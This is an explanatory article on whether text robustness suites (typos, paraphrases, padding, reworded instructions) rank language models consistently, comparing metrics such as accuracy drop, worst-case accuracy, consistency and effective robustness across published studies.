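# Do different text robustness suites rank language models consistently?

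## What robustness suites are and what it means for two of them to agree

A language model is a program that replies to text with text. Developers usually measure how good one is by counting its correct answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. Benchmark questions are cleanly written, but users misspell words, leave words out, paste in stray line breaks and phrase the same request in many ways. A text robustness suite tests how this difference affects a model. It consists of a fixed collection of changes to the text of questions, settings for how strongly to apply them, and rules for scoring the replies.

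Many such suites now exist, and someone who picks a model because it did well on one would want to know whether another would rank the models in the same order. Rankings by accuracy on altered text mostly agree across suites, but rankings by how much accuracy a model loses agree much less.

### Changing a question without changing its answer

A perturbation is a change to an input that is meant to leave the correct answer as it was. Here is one question in four versions:

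- Original: Which gas do plants absorb from the air during photosynthesis?
- Typo: Which gas do plants absrob from the air druing photosynthesis?
- Synonym: Which gas do plants take up from the air during photosynthesis?
- Paraphrase: During photosynthesis, plants draw one gas out of the air. What is it?

The answer is carbon dioxide in every version. If a model gets the original right and the misspelt version wrong, it wasn't missing the fact, so the misspelling must have caused the error, barring chance variation between runs. This inference holds only if the correct answer has stayed the same. If a perturbation accidentally changes it, a model loses a point for answering the altered question correctly and gains one for giving the original answer.

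*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021), a survey, defines robustness for a model f that has learned from inputs x with correct answers y. A tester draws altered pairs (x′, y′) and measures the expected share of cases in which f(x′) = y′. Most work on small text changes also assumes that y′ = y, meaning that the correct answer stays the same, but the survey warns that this assumption often fails. How often it fails depends a good deal on the method. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had people check the output of automatic attacks on language models, and about 90% of the altered examples had either changed meaning or misled the human readers too. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used milder changes, with a language model as the main judge, and found five failures in 2,400. All five came from edits to words that carried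 the logic of a question, such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a quantitative relation.

Keeping the answer is also a looser requirement than keeping the meaning, because a question with a word missing can easily read as a different message and still have the same answer. Romanou and colleagues require only that the expected answer survive and that nothing needed to reach it go missing. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software catalogue of perturbations, instead had a language model judge whether two texts mean the same. Only 74% of word-level changes passed, although much the same edits (typos, dropped function words, split words) passed almost without exception in Brittlebench. The two figures are not a clean comparison, since the texts and settings differed.

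A perturbation family is a set of perturbations of the same kind, such as typos, synonym swaps, paraphrases or added whitespace. The boundaries between families are a matter of convention. Tran sorts 68 perturbations into 11 families, while Romanou and colleagues use four. Both schemes count typos as a word-level change, but several others count them as a character-level change. Two suites' scores for "word-level robustness" may therefore measure the effects of different edits. Severity is how much of the input a perturbation changes, for example the number of typos in a question.

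### Six suites

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, in which testers write sentence templates and fill the slots from word lists. A template with slots for a negation, a verb and a thing yields "I didn't love the food" and any number of sentences like it. CheckList's invariance tests then alter a text in a way that should not matter and count how often the model's prediction changes. (It also has tests in which the prediction ought to change. Those are useful, but they are not perturbations in the sense above.)

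TextFlint (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a library from which users assemble their own test. It supplies 20 transformations for general use and 60 for particular tasks, and users can chain them. AdvGLUE, from the Adversarial GLUE paper, is a finished set of examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, an established set of language-understanding tests. They kept a machine-made example only if it fooled all three models used as stand-ins for language models in general, and if human annotators still gave the original answer.

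*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) is a broad evaluation that measures robustness among other properties. Its perturbations are mild and natural, such as common misspellings and changed capitals. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) alters the instruction before the test item, such as one telling the model to classify a review or solve a problem, and leaves the item itself unchanged. It includes 4,788 altered instructions, and at least 85% of participants in a human check found them acceptable.

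Brittlebench is the most recent of the six. It applies four families of perturbation to existing benchmarks, mainly multiple-choice ones: manipulated words, added context such as a persona or an emotional plea, padding with stray characters at either end, and paraphrase.

### Where two suites can differ

Two suites can differ in which transformations they contain, how severe these are, whether the changes are chosen at random or by a search, what the underlying task is, how each answer is scored, and how the scores are combined into one number.

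Even "typo" covers several transformations. In CheckList, it means swapping one character with its neighbour. TextFlint has separate transformations for randomly inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing a letter, for common misspellings ("difinately"), for hitting the wrong key, and for text-scanning errors that turn "like" into "l1ke". In the testing framework described in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), typos come only from adjacent keys. Tran complains that each research group writes its own version of the perturbations it needs, and that small differences between versions make it impossible to compare robustness figures from different studies directly.

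Severity varies at least as widely. A CheckList typo test swaps one pair of letters, while Brittlebench by default gives every word a 50% chance of a typo. Wang and colleagues excluded word-level examples from AdvGLUE if more than 15% of the words had changed. TextFlint lets users change the rate.

What a ranking means depends partly on whether a suite changes text at random or searches for changes that make a model fail. TextFlint contains both methods: its transformations run without querying the model under test, whereas its attack recipes use the model's own prediction scores to find a change that makes it fail. HELM leaves out searched changes because they take too many queries to each model. PromptRobust relies heavily on them, searching for an altered instruction that makes a model fail across a whole dataset. This search would have cost too much for GPT-4, so Zhu and colleagues tested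 it with the instructions found by attacking ChatGPT, which was probably an easier test. AdvGLUE is fairer in this respect because it gives every model the same text. However, that text had to fool BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, so a model that happens to share their weaknesses may rank lower than it would on random changes.

Whether an edit is a fair test, and what kind of failure it causes, also depends on the task. Gui and colleagues give the example of changing "There is an apple on the desk" to "There is an imponderable on the desk". This is a fair test for a program that labels nouns and verbs, since the new word is still a noun, but not for one that answers questions about what the sentence means. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming problems, models copied the broken words into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. That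 kind of failure cannot happen on a multiple-choice question, where the model only has to name a letter.

Two tests that use the same transformations can still differ in how they score outputs and combine the scores. *Dynaboard* (2021), an evaluation platform, uses TextFlint's typo-type transformations but measures the percentage of predictions that stay the same, whether right or wrong. TextFlint's own reports show the change in performance. HELM takes a model's worst result across the versions of each question, whereas PromptRobust averages the relative drop in performance.

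### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Because suites can differ this much, two of them will seldom produce the same scores. They may still rank models in the same order, and a rank correlation measures how closely their rankings match. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, with values near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Two versions are commonly used.

Spearman's rho starts from the gap d between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties,

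ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau looks at models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they do not, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose two suites rank six models identically except that the third and fourth are swapped. Those two models' ranks each differ by 1 and the rest by 0, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Six models make 15 pairs, of which 14 are concordant and one is discordant, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Because the same disagreement gives different values of ρ and τ, a ρ from one paper is not directly comparable with a τ from another.

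Rho is also more sensitive than τ to a large change in one model's rank. With six models, swapping the first and second, the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth gives three discordant pairs and τ = 0.60. Moving the top model to fourth place while keeping the others in order also gives three discordant pairs and τ = 0.60. Rho is 0.83 in the first case and 0.66 in the second, because it squares the gaps in rank, so one long fall counts for more than several short ones.

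Tau is easy to interpret because, without ties, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.87 means 93% of pairs. As a baseline, *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports tau between unperturbed mathematics benchmarks: 0.88 between MATH-500 and a set of AMC competition problems, and roughly 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024 (also a competition set) and the other benchmarks. At the low end of that range, two mathematics benchmarks disagree on nearly one pair in five.

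The meaning of these figures depends on how many models are ranked. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), a study of reworded benchmarks, counts a tau above 0.9 as strict agreement and above 0.8 as moderate agreement. With twenty models, two rankings can order nine of the 190 pairs differently and still have a tau above 0.9. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers tau to 0.87, so only identical rankings meet the strict threshold. Romanou and colleagues compute their Spearman rank correlations on six models.

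Neither coefficient measures how far apart the scores are. When two models trade places, the swap counts the same whether their scores differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points. *On the Empirical Agreement Between Compression and Program-Execution Approaches to Algorithmic Complexity*, which uses both measures in another field, notes that rho becomes unstable when the values hardly vary. This is a concern for robustness because models often lose similar amounts of accuracy.

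### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Testing whether altered text preserves the clean ranking, the order of models by accuracy on the original questions, takes only one suite. Romanou and colleagues rank their models on a benchmark, rank them again after a perturbation, and correlate the two rankings. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* does much the same with rewordings.

Two suites can agree on the clean ranking and still disagree on the robustness ranking, as the invented figures below show. They give accuracy in per cent for four models and, in the columns headed "lost", the percentage points each model lost.

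| Model | Original text | Suite 1 | Lost | Suite 2 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 89 | 1 | 86 | 4 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 2 | 77 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 67 | 3 | 68 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 56 | 4 | 59 | 1 |

Both suites rank the four models by accuracy on altered text in the same order as on clean text, so they agree perfectly with each other. When the models are ranked by how much accuracy they lose, one suite's order is the exact reverse of the other's, so Model A is the most robust of the four on one suite and the least robust on the other.

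No published study appears to have run several separate suites on the same models and correlated the robustness rankings, which would be direct evidence on this question. The closest evidence compares perturbation families within a single suite. These comparisons use the same models, questions and scoring rule, so they probably show more agreement than comparisons between suites from different teams would.

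The remaining question is whether gains transfer, that is, whether a model that gets better at misspelt text after training on it also gets better at paraphrases. (Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues use "transferability" to mean whether an altered text that fools one model also fools another.) A correlation across models cannot show whether gains transfer. Larger models might resist both typos and paraphrases better than smaller ones, which would make the two rankings agree, even if training any one of them on typos did nothing for its handling of paraphrases. Testing for transfer requires training a model on one family of alterations and testing it on another.

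## Different scores called robustness, and the different rankings they give

Papers use the word "robustness" for the accuracy a model loses when questions are misspelt, for how often its answers change, and for its accuracy on the misspelt questions. A program that answers "C" to every four-option question is perfectly robust by the first two measures, both common, because its answers never change and it loses no accuracy. If each letter is correct equally often, it gets 25% of the questions right, whether original or misspelt, so by the third measure it is no better than guessing.

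### Accuracy on altered text and accuracy lost

Take n questions, each in an original version (version 0) and m altered versions. Let s(i, j) be 1 if a model answers version j of question i correctly and 0 if it does not. Clean accuracy, C, is the average of s(i, 0) over all questions. Perturbed accuracy, P, is the average of s(i, j) over all questions and all altered versions. The drop is

D = C − P.

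Perturbed accuracy depends mostly on whether a model knows the answers in the first place. It is the right score for someone who only wants the model that will do best on messy text. The drop in accuracy from clean to perturbed text compares each model with itself, so a model gets no credit for knowing more answers. But this score also favors models with low clean accuracy, because they have fewer points to lose.

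One common adjustment divides the absolute drop by clean accuracy, which gives the relative drop (C − P)/C. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists both the absolute and the percentage difference as "accuracy drop". A reported drop of 20% from a clean accuracy of 80% could therefore mean a fall to 60% or to 64%.

On multiple-choice questions part of clean accuracy is luck, and a perturbation cannot do much to luck. If c is the accuracy of pure guessing (25% with four options), the drop relative to above-chance accuracy is

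(C − P)/(C − c).

Under simple assumptions, this ratio is the share of the questions a model knows that the altered wording turns into guesses. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, so that C = k + (1 − k)c. If the altered wording turns a share q of the known questions into guesses, accuracy drops by kq(1 − c), which equals q(C − c). Dividing by C − c leaves q. Real models don't divide questions so cleanly into known and guessed, and the ratio becomes erratic when C is close to c.

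### Worst-case accuracy and why it follows clean accuracy

Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every tested version:

W = the average over questions of the smallest s(i, j).

This score gives a model credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. It suits users who need to rely on an answer however they type the question. The score also depends on how many versions a suite tests, because adding a version can lower it but never raise it.

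*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* scores robustness in this way, and always counts the original text among the versions. When it compared 30 models in 2022, it found an extremely strong correlation between accuracy and robustness in all its scenarios. Much of that correlation follows from the definition. A question counts towards W only if it already counts towards C, so W can never exceed C, and

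W = C × (the share of originally correct answers that survive every alteration).

If models differ widely in clean accuracy (C) but only slightly in the share of correct answers they keep under perturbation, ranking them by W gives nearly the same order as ranking them by C. A model that answers 40% of the original questions correctly and keeps all of those answers under perturbation has a W of 40%. A model that starts at 90% and loses a third of its correct answers has a W of 60%, so it ranks higher even though perturbation affects it much more.

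HELM attributes the correlation between clean and worst-case accuracy partly to the choice of measure, and it reports exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, TNLG v2 (530B) scored 72.6% on the original text, the third-best result, but 38.9% on the perturbed text. BLOOM (176B) ranked considerably higher for robustness than for accuracy. Worst-case accuracy therefore adds some information to clean accuracy, but the correlation between them is poor evidence that accurate models cope better with typos. The share of clean accuracy that remains after perturbation would be a fairer test.

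### Consistency

Consistency is the share of questions that a model answers the same way in every version, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) measured it across 24 versions of each question. Some versions changed the wording or added a random string; others changed the worked examples in the prompt or the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words.

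A highly accurate model will score fairly well on consistency because each question has only one right answer. To account for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how consistent a model would be if its errors fell randomly across versions of the questions. For a model with accuracy p on each of 24 versions, this baseline is about p²⁴, or 38% for p = 0.96. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, models with accuracies of 95% to 97% had random baselines of 33% to 54% but actual consistencies of 81% to 94%, because their errors tended to fall on the same questions. Models with similar accuracy could still differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their consistencies were 78% and 56%.

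*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), an evaluation framework from NVIDIA, uses a more lenient version of consistency, the share of all pairs of a model's answers to a question that match. If nine answers out of ten agree, strict consistency scores the question 0, while the pairwise version scores it 80%, because 36 of the 45 pairs match. Two suites that both report "consistency" may therefore penalise an occasional inconsistent answer very differently.

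In Nalbandyan and colleagues' results, more accurate models are generally more consistent too, but some pairs of models rank differently on the two measures. When they reordered the answer options on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question, Yi-1.5 34B averaged 52.0% accuracy and 61.6% consistency. The much smaller Qwen-2 7B was less accurate, at 44.4%, but changed its answers less often, with 65.9% consistency. They argue that of two equally accurate models, the one that repeats its mistakes is preferable. That may be true for a developer looking for faults, but a user who checks an answer by asking twice is better served by a model whose mistakes vary.

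With only one altered version, the share of answers that change is called the flip rate, and it equals 1 minus consistency. Three kinds of change add up to it: right to wrong (a), wrong to right (b), and one wrong answer to another (w). So

flip rate = a + b + w, while drop = a − b.

Two models can have the same flip rate (the share of answers that change) but lose different amounts of accuracy. Their flip rates can also be very different when the accuracy loss is the same. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, put a false health claim, labelled as unsupported, in front of 300 questions. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-Nano gave up more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B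 more often swapped one wrong answer for another. The totals don't establish this, because Qwen2.5-7B could instead have changed more wrong answers to right ones. The two-point gap is also only six questions.

### An effect size for each question

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) objects to computing the relative drop for each question and then averaging, as PromptRobust does. The relative drop is 1 − p/o, where o is a model's score on the original question and p is its average score on the altered versions. It is undefined if the model got the original wrong and some altered version right, so the average leaves out these questions, even though the altered wording helped on them. The measure is also asymmetric, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 0.875 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −7.

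Their replacement is Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions, rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

H = (2/π)(arcsin √p − arcsin √o).

The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 now gives −0.5, and the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives 0.5. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where the same difference is easier to detect statistically. A fall from 1.0 to 0.8 therefore gives about −0.30, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives about −0.14.

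A suite can average H with its sign, so that gains on some questions cancel losses on others, or it can average the absolute value of H. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama3-Instruct (70B) had a signed average of −0.04 and an absolute average of 0.15. Its accuracy fell only from 37% to 33%, but the altered wording moved many answers in both directions. The signed average is similar to the drop, and the absolute average is closer to a flip rate.

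The absolute version solves the arithmetical problems of the relative drop but still favours models that know little. A model that gets a question wrong in every version scores a perfect 0 on it. The seven models that Ackerman and colleagues tested on PopQA illustrate the effect:

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Average absolute effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
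| Granite-Instruct | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Granite-Chat | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Llama2-Chat | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The ranking by robustness is almost the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Dividing the effect by accuracy gives between 0.38 and 0.47 for every model, so most of the apparent difference in robustness comes from the difference in accuracy. But on BoolQ, where accuracies ran from 81% to 97%, the most accurate model, Flan-UL2, was also the steadiest. A likely reason is that answers change mainly on questions at the edge of a model's ability. Stronger models have more of these questions on a hard test, while weaker models have more on an easy one.

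### Effective robustness

Researchers in image recognition had already met this difficulty. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two classifiers tested on a standard set of images and then a harder one. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and model B's from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on the harder images, but it lost 14 percentage points and A lost only 5. Neither comparison takes into account that accurate classifiers usually do better on the harder images too.

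Their answer is to ask how a model does compared with what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect:

effective robustness = P − β(C),

where β(C) is the accuracy on the harder set that an ordinary model with clean accuracy C would reach. They estimated β from 78 models trained without any special attention to robustness, by plotting accuracy on the harder set against clean accuracy and fitting a line. (Both axes used a logit scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%.) A model on the line scores zero. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy reached, say, 68% on the harder set and those with 90% reached 79%, A would score +7 and B −3.

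A training method can lift a model above the line while lowering both of its accuracies, so a high score here does not make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the harder set when a given method is used. In their study, classifiers trained on images altered to fool them stood an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But the training had lowered their accuracy on that test, giving an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

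*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to text, with more than 350 models and 16 datasets. The reference was SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages from Wikipedia articles. The other 15 datasets drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, news articles and school exams. In many cases performance on SQuAD alone determined performance elsewhere, and two training methods meant to improve robustness left models on the same line. Only models that answered from instructions or a few examples, without further training on SQuAD, sat well above the line. The best fully trained model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that learned from examples in the prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

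These were naturally different questions rather than altered copies of the same ones, so the line for a typo suite could look quite different. The method also applies to a typo suite if enough models have been tested on it to fit a line. The scores also depend on which models are used in the fit, so the same model could be above expectation on one suite and below it on another because their reference models differ.

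### One set of results under several scores

The per-model results in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* make it possible to compare these measures on real data. The study ran 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on three benchmarks:

- MMLU, with 15,858 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.
- SQuAD, in a sample of 1,000 questions.
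- AMEGA, with 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, where a language model marks each answer against medical guidelines and a case is worth up to 50 points.

For the synonym changes, Llama-3.3-70B was told to rewrite each item while keeping its meaning and any specialist terms. For the syntax changes, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, fixed rules determined the possible rearrangements, such as active to passive, and Llama carried one out. All the tested models answered without worked examples and with randomness switched off.

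The synonym changes did not always follow the instruction about specialist terms. In the study's example, the answer to a question about Abraham Maslow was changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A model may get the altered version wrong only because the theory's usual name is missing. Changes like this probably caused some of the losses on MMLU.

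The table below gives the average drop, Kendall's tau between the rankings of the 23 models before and after the change, and the correlation (r) between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop. A positive r means that larger models tended to lose more. Drops are in percentage points, except for AMEGA, where they are in points out of 50. For SQuAD, the drop is in F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

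| Benchmark | Drop, synonyms | Drop, syntax | Tau, synonyms | Tau, syntax | r with size, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| SQuAD | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 | −0.67 |

The models stay in much the same order when ranked by accuracy. The size of the average drop is a poor guide to how far the order changes, since synonym changes on MMLU caused the largest losses and left the ranking almost intact. The order depends more on how the drops compare with the gaps between models. Clean accuracy on MMLU ranged from 13% to 86%, and no model lost more than 10.2 points. On AMEGA, 15 of the 23 models scored between 34 and 40 points, so a loss of one or two points could move a model several places. The rankings could disagree somewhat more than the central values of tau suggest, since the lower ends of the 95%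 confidence intervals reach 0.75 for syntax changes on SQuAD and AMEGA.

Under synonym changes, larger models' scores dropped more on MMLU and less on the other two benchmarks. Syntax changes produced the same pattern, with correlations between model size and drop of 0.72 on MMLU and −0.79 on SQuAD. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* concludes that the effect of size on robustness depends on the task. However, the MMLU result depends heavily on using the drop as the robustness score. Across the 23 models, the synonym drop correlates with clean accuracy at about 0.94, so it is very nearly a second measure of clean accuracy.

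The table compares six of the models on different robustness scores, all for MMLU with synonym changes. The models are in order of absolute drop. The last column gives effective robustness in percentage points, measured from a straight line fitted to all 23 models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Drop | Drop as share of above-chance accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
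| gemma-3-1b | 38.8 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 20% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0 | 51.0 | 7.0 | 21% | −0.6 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 84.9 | 76.1 | 8.8 | 15% | +1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 76.4 | 9.7 | 16% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 56.3 | 9.7 | 24% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 69.6 | 59.4 | 10.2 | 23% | −2.1 |

As a share of its score above chance, gemma-3-1b lost 2.7/(38.8 − 25), or about 20%, and GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7/(86.1 − 25), or about 16%. The smaller model lost fewer points but a larger share of its above-chance score.

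GPT-OSS-120b ranks first by perturbed accuracy, gemma-3-1b by absolute drop, and gemini-2.5-flash by both remaining scores. Gemma-3-1b also has the lowest perturbed accuracy. Perturbed accuracy and absolute drop rank 11 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders, even though both are calculated from the same answers. Switching from absolute drop to its above-chance version reverses five pairs. GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-4B both have an absolute drop of 9.7 points, but their above-chance drops differ by eight percentage points.

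Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-Nano are nearly equal in the last two columns, and gaps that small could easily be sampling error. The straight line also makes the strongest models look slightly more robust than they are, because it keeps predicting larger drops while the actual drops level off at roughly 8 to 10 points among models with clean accuracy above 75%. Fitting a curve instead would bring gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-OSS-120b closer to zero.

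Dividing the accuracy loss by above-chance accuracy also changes the finding about size. The three models whose names give at least 70 billion parameters lost 16% to 17% of their above-chance accuracy on MMLU. The six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that scored well above chance lost 18% to 24%. By this score, the larger models were more robust on MMLU, as they were on SQuAD and AMEGA.

The two weakest models have to be left out of that comparison. Llama-3.2-1B had a clean accuracy of 25.7% and lost 0.9 points, which is 129% of its above-chance accuracy. Gemma-3-270m scored 13.3%, well below chance, perhaps because many of its replies contained no valid option. It gained 0.3 points under synonym changes, but the formula turns this gain into a 3% loss because it divides one negative number by another. Measured by points lost, these two look like the most robust models in the study.

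On SQuAD and AMEGA, a model can't earn a quarter of the marks by guessing letters, but high scorers still have more points to lose than low scorers. If every model lost the same proportion of its score, larger models would lose more points on these benchmarks too, yet they lose fewer. On AMEGA, gemma-3-270m lost 4.0 of its 15.7 points under synonym changes, while GPT-OSS-120b lost 0.5 of its 39.8. The smaller model is therefore more fragile on that benchmark whether the drop is measured in points or as a proportion of the original score.

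## Whether the order of models by accuracy survives changes to the text

When *Same Meaning, Different Scores* replaced words in MMLU with synonyms, only two of the 253 pairs of models changed order. The models in both pairs had originally scored less than a point apart. If altering the text usually preserved the order this well, suites that rank models by accuracy on altered text would produce similar rankings, even if they altered the text in very different ways.

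Simple counting shows how closely they would have to agree. Suppose two suites alter the same questions, and that the first reverses a share a of the pairs in the clean ranking and the second a share b. The suites disagree with each other only on pairs that one of them reverses and the other does not, which is at most a + b of all pairs. In terms of Kendall's tau, and ignoring ties,

τ₁₂ ≥ τ₁ + τ₂ − 1,

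where τ₁ and τ₂ compare each suite's ranking with the clean one and τ₁₂ compares the two suites' rankings with each other. If τ₁ and τ₂ are both 0.9, the suites must agree with a tau of at least 0.8. If both are 0.56, the minimum is 0.12, which guarantees almost nothing. Published values include both of these cases. (Suites built on different benchmarks have no such guarantee, because their clean rankings may already differ.)

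### Paraphrased questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks: ARC-C, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. The answer options kept their wording and order, and every prompt used the same instruction to reply with only an option's number.

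To rank the models on reworded text, the researchers picked one version of each question at random, either the original or a paraphrase, and computed each model's accuracy on the mixture. They did this 1,000 times and ranked the models by median accuracy. On all six benchmarks, Kendall's tau between this ranking and the ranking on the original questions was above 0.9, so more than 95% of pairs of models kept their order.

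The scores were less stable than the ranking. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the reworded questions, and only one did better. Across the benchmarks, models on average gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of questions over the six versions of each. Many individual answers can therefore change without much effect on the ranking, as long as the changes lower most models' scores by about the same amount.

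Some features of the design favour a stable order. If all six versions were equally likely, a sixth of each mixture was original text, and the rest averaged over five different wordings. A benchmark reworded only one way could reorder the models more. The 34 models also differ widely in ability, with average accuracies from 24% to 87%. Six of them average 24%, and their scores on every benchmark are nearly identical to one another's, which suggests that they chose the same option number whatever the question. If so, rewording the questions can't change the order of those six.

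Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases on a large scale. They argue that the paraphrases kept the original meaning because models' answers became steadily more varied as more paraphrases were added, whatever the order in which they were added. Faulty paraphrases could produce that pattern too. But a paraphrase that accidentally changes the correct answer lowers the score of every model that would have got the question right, so such faults would exaggerate the drop in accuracy more than they would change the order of the models.

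### Padding, shuffled options and reworded instructions

Rankings were much less stable in Brittlebench, which ranked six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), three from the Qwen3 family and three from the Llama family. Romanou and colleagues found that applying a single one of the benchmark's 15 perturbations changed the models' order on a task in 63% of cases.

The table gives Spearman's rho, averaged over tasks, between the rankings before and after some of the perturbations. Zero-shot prompts contain only the question, and few-shot prompts also contain some worked examples.

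| Perturbation | Mean rho, zero-shot | Mean rho, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Added persona | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Dropped function words | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Newlines at both ends | 0.63 | 0.74 |

With six models, a rho of 0.91 corresponds to between one and two swaps of neighbouring models per task. The 0.63 for newlines is about what you would get if the top model fell to fourth place. Oddly, adding five blank lines to each end of a prompt reorders the models more than misspelling half the words.

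Two studies from 2024 had already reported large changes of order. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 models on MMLU. For one experiment they took three subjects, about 300 questions, and edited them by hand so that no option referred to another by its position. Shuffling the options then gave a tau of 0.564 with the original ranking, which means that 12 of the 55 pairs had changed places. One model, Yi-6B, fell from third to ninth. (Their text defines the reported statistic as (τ + 1)/2, but the published accuracies reproduce the figure as ordinary tau.)

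The models in that study tended to favour certain positions or letters. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct answer to the same position in every question of the full benchmark, scores depended heavily on which letter a model preferred. Llama 2 7B came last on the original questions with 42%, first with 66% when the answer was always A, and last again with 23% when it was always D. Replacing the letters A to D with unusual symbols gave a tau of about 0.7. Small edits to the instruction, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left tau above 0.9.

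The other study, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), kept the test items the same and reworded the instructions. A language model wrote the rewordings, and a team member removed the faulty ones. This left about 240 instructions per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and about 175 per task for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Up to 16 models then attempted 100 items with each instruction.

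With so many rankings to compare, they used Kendall's W, which measures the agreement among m rankings at once and runs from 0 to 1. It is easy to convert to the more familiar coefficient, because without ties the mean rho over all pairs of rankings is

(mW − 1)/(m − 1),

which is very close to W when m is in the hundreds. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. On LMENTRY, then, two wordings of the same instruction typically gave only loosely related rankings.

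Mizrahi and colleagues also report that in 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings gave a negative tau, meaning that most pairs of models changed places. But 240 wordings can be paired in more than 28,000 ways, and this result describes only the worst pair in each task. The W values are better evidence because they cover all the wordings.

### Why both results can hold

"The order changed in 63% of cases" and "tau stayed above 0.9" are compatible findings because they measure different things. A single swap of neighbours counts as a change of order, and more models give more chances for one. Suppose each pair of neighbours has an 18% chance of changing places, independently of the others. Six models have five such pairs, so the order changes in 1 − 0.82⁵, or 63%, of cases, and tau averages 0.88. With 34 models and 33 such pairs, the order changes in 99.9% of cases, but tau averages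 0.98. By the test that produced the 63%, the rankings in the study by Lunardi and colleagues would probably count as changed on every benchmark.

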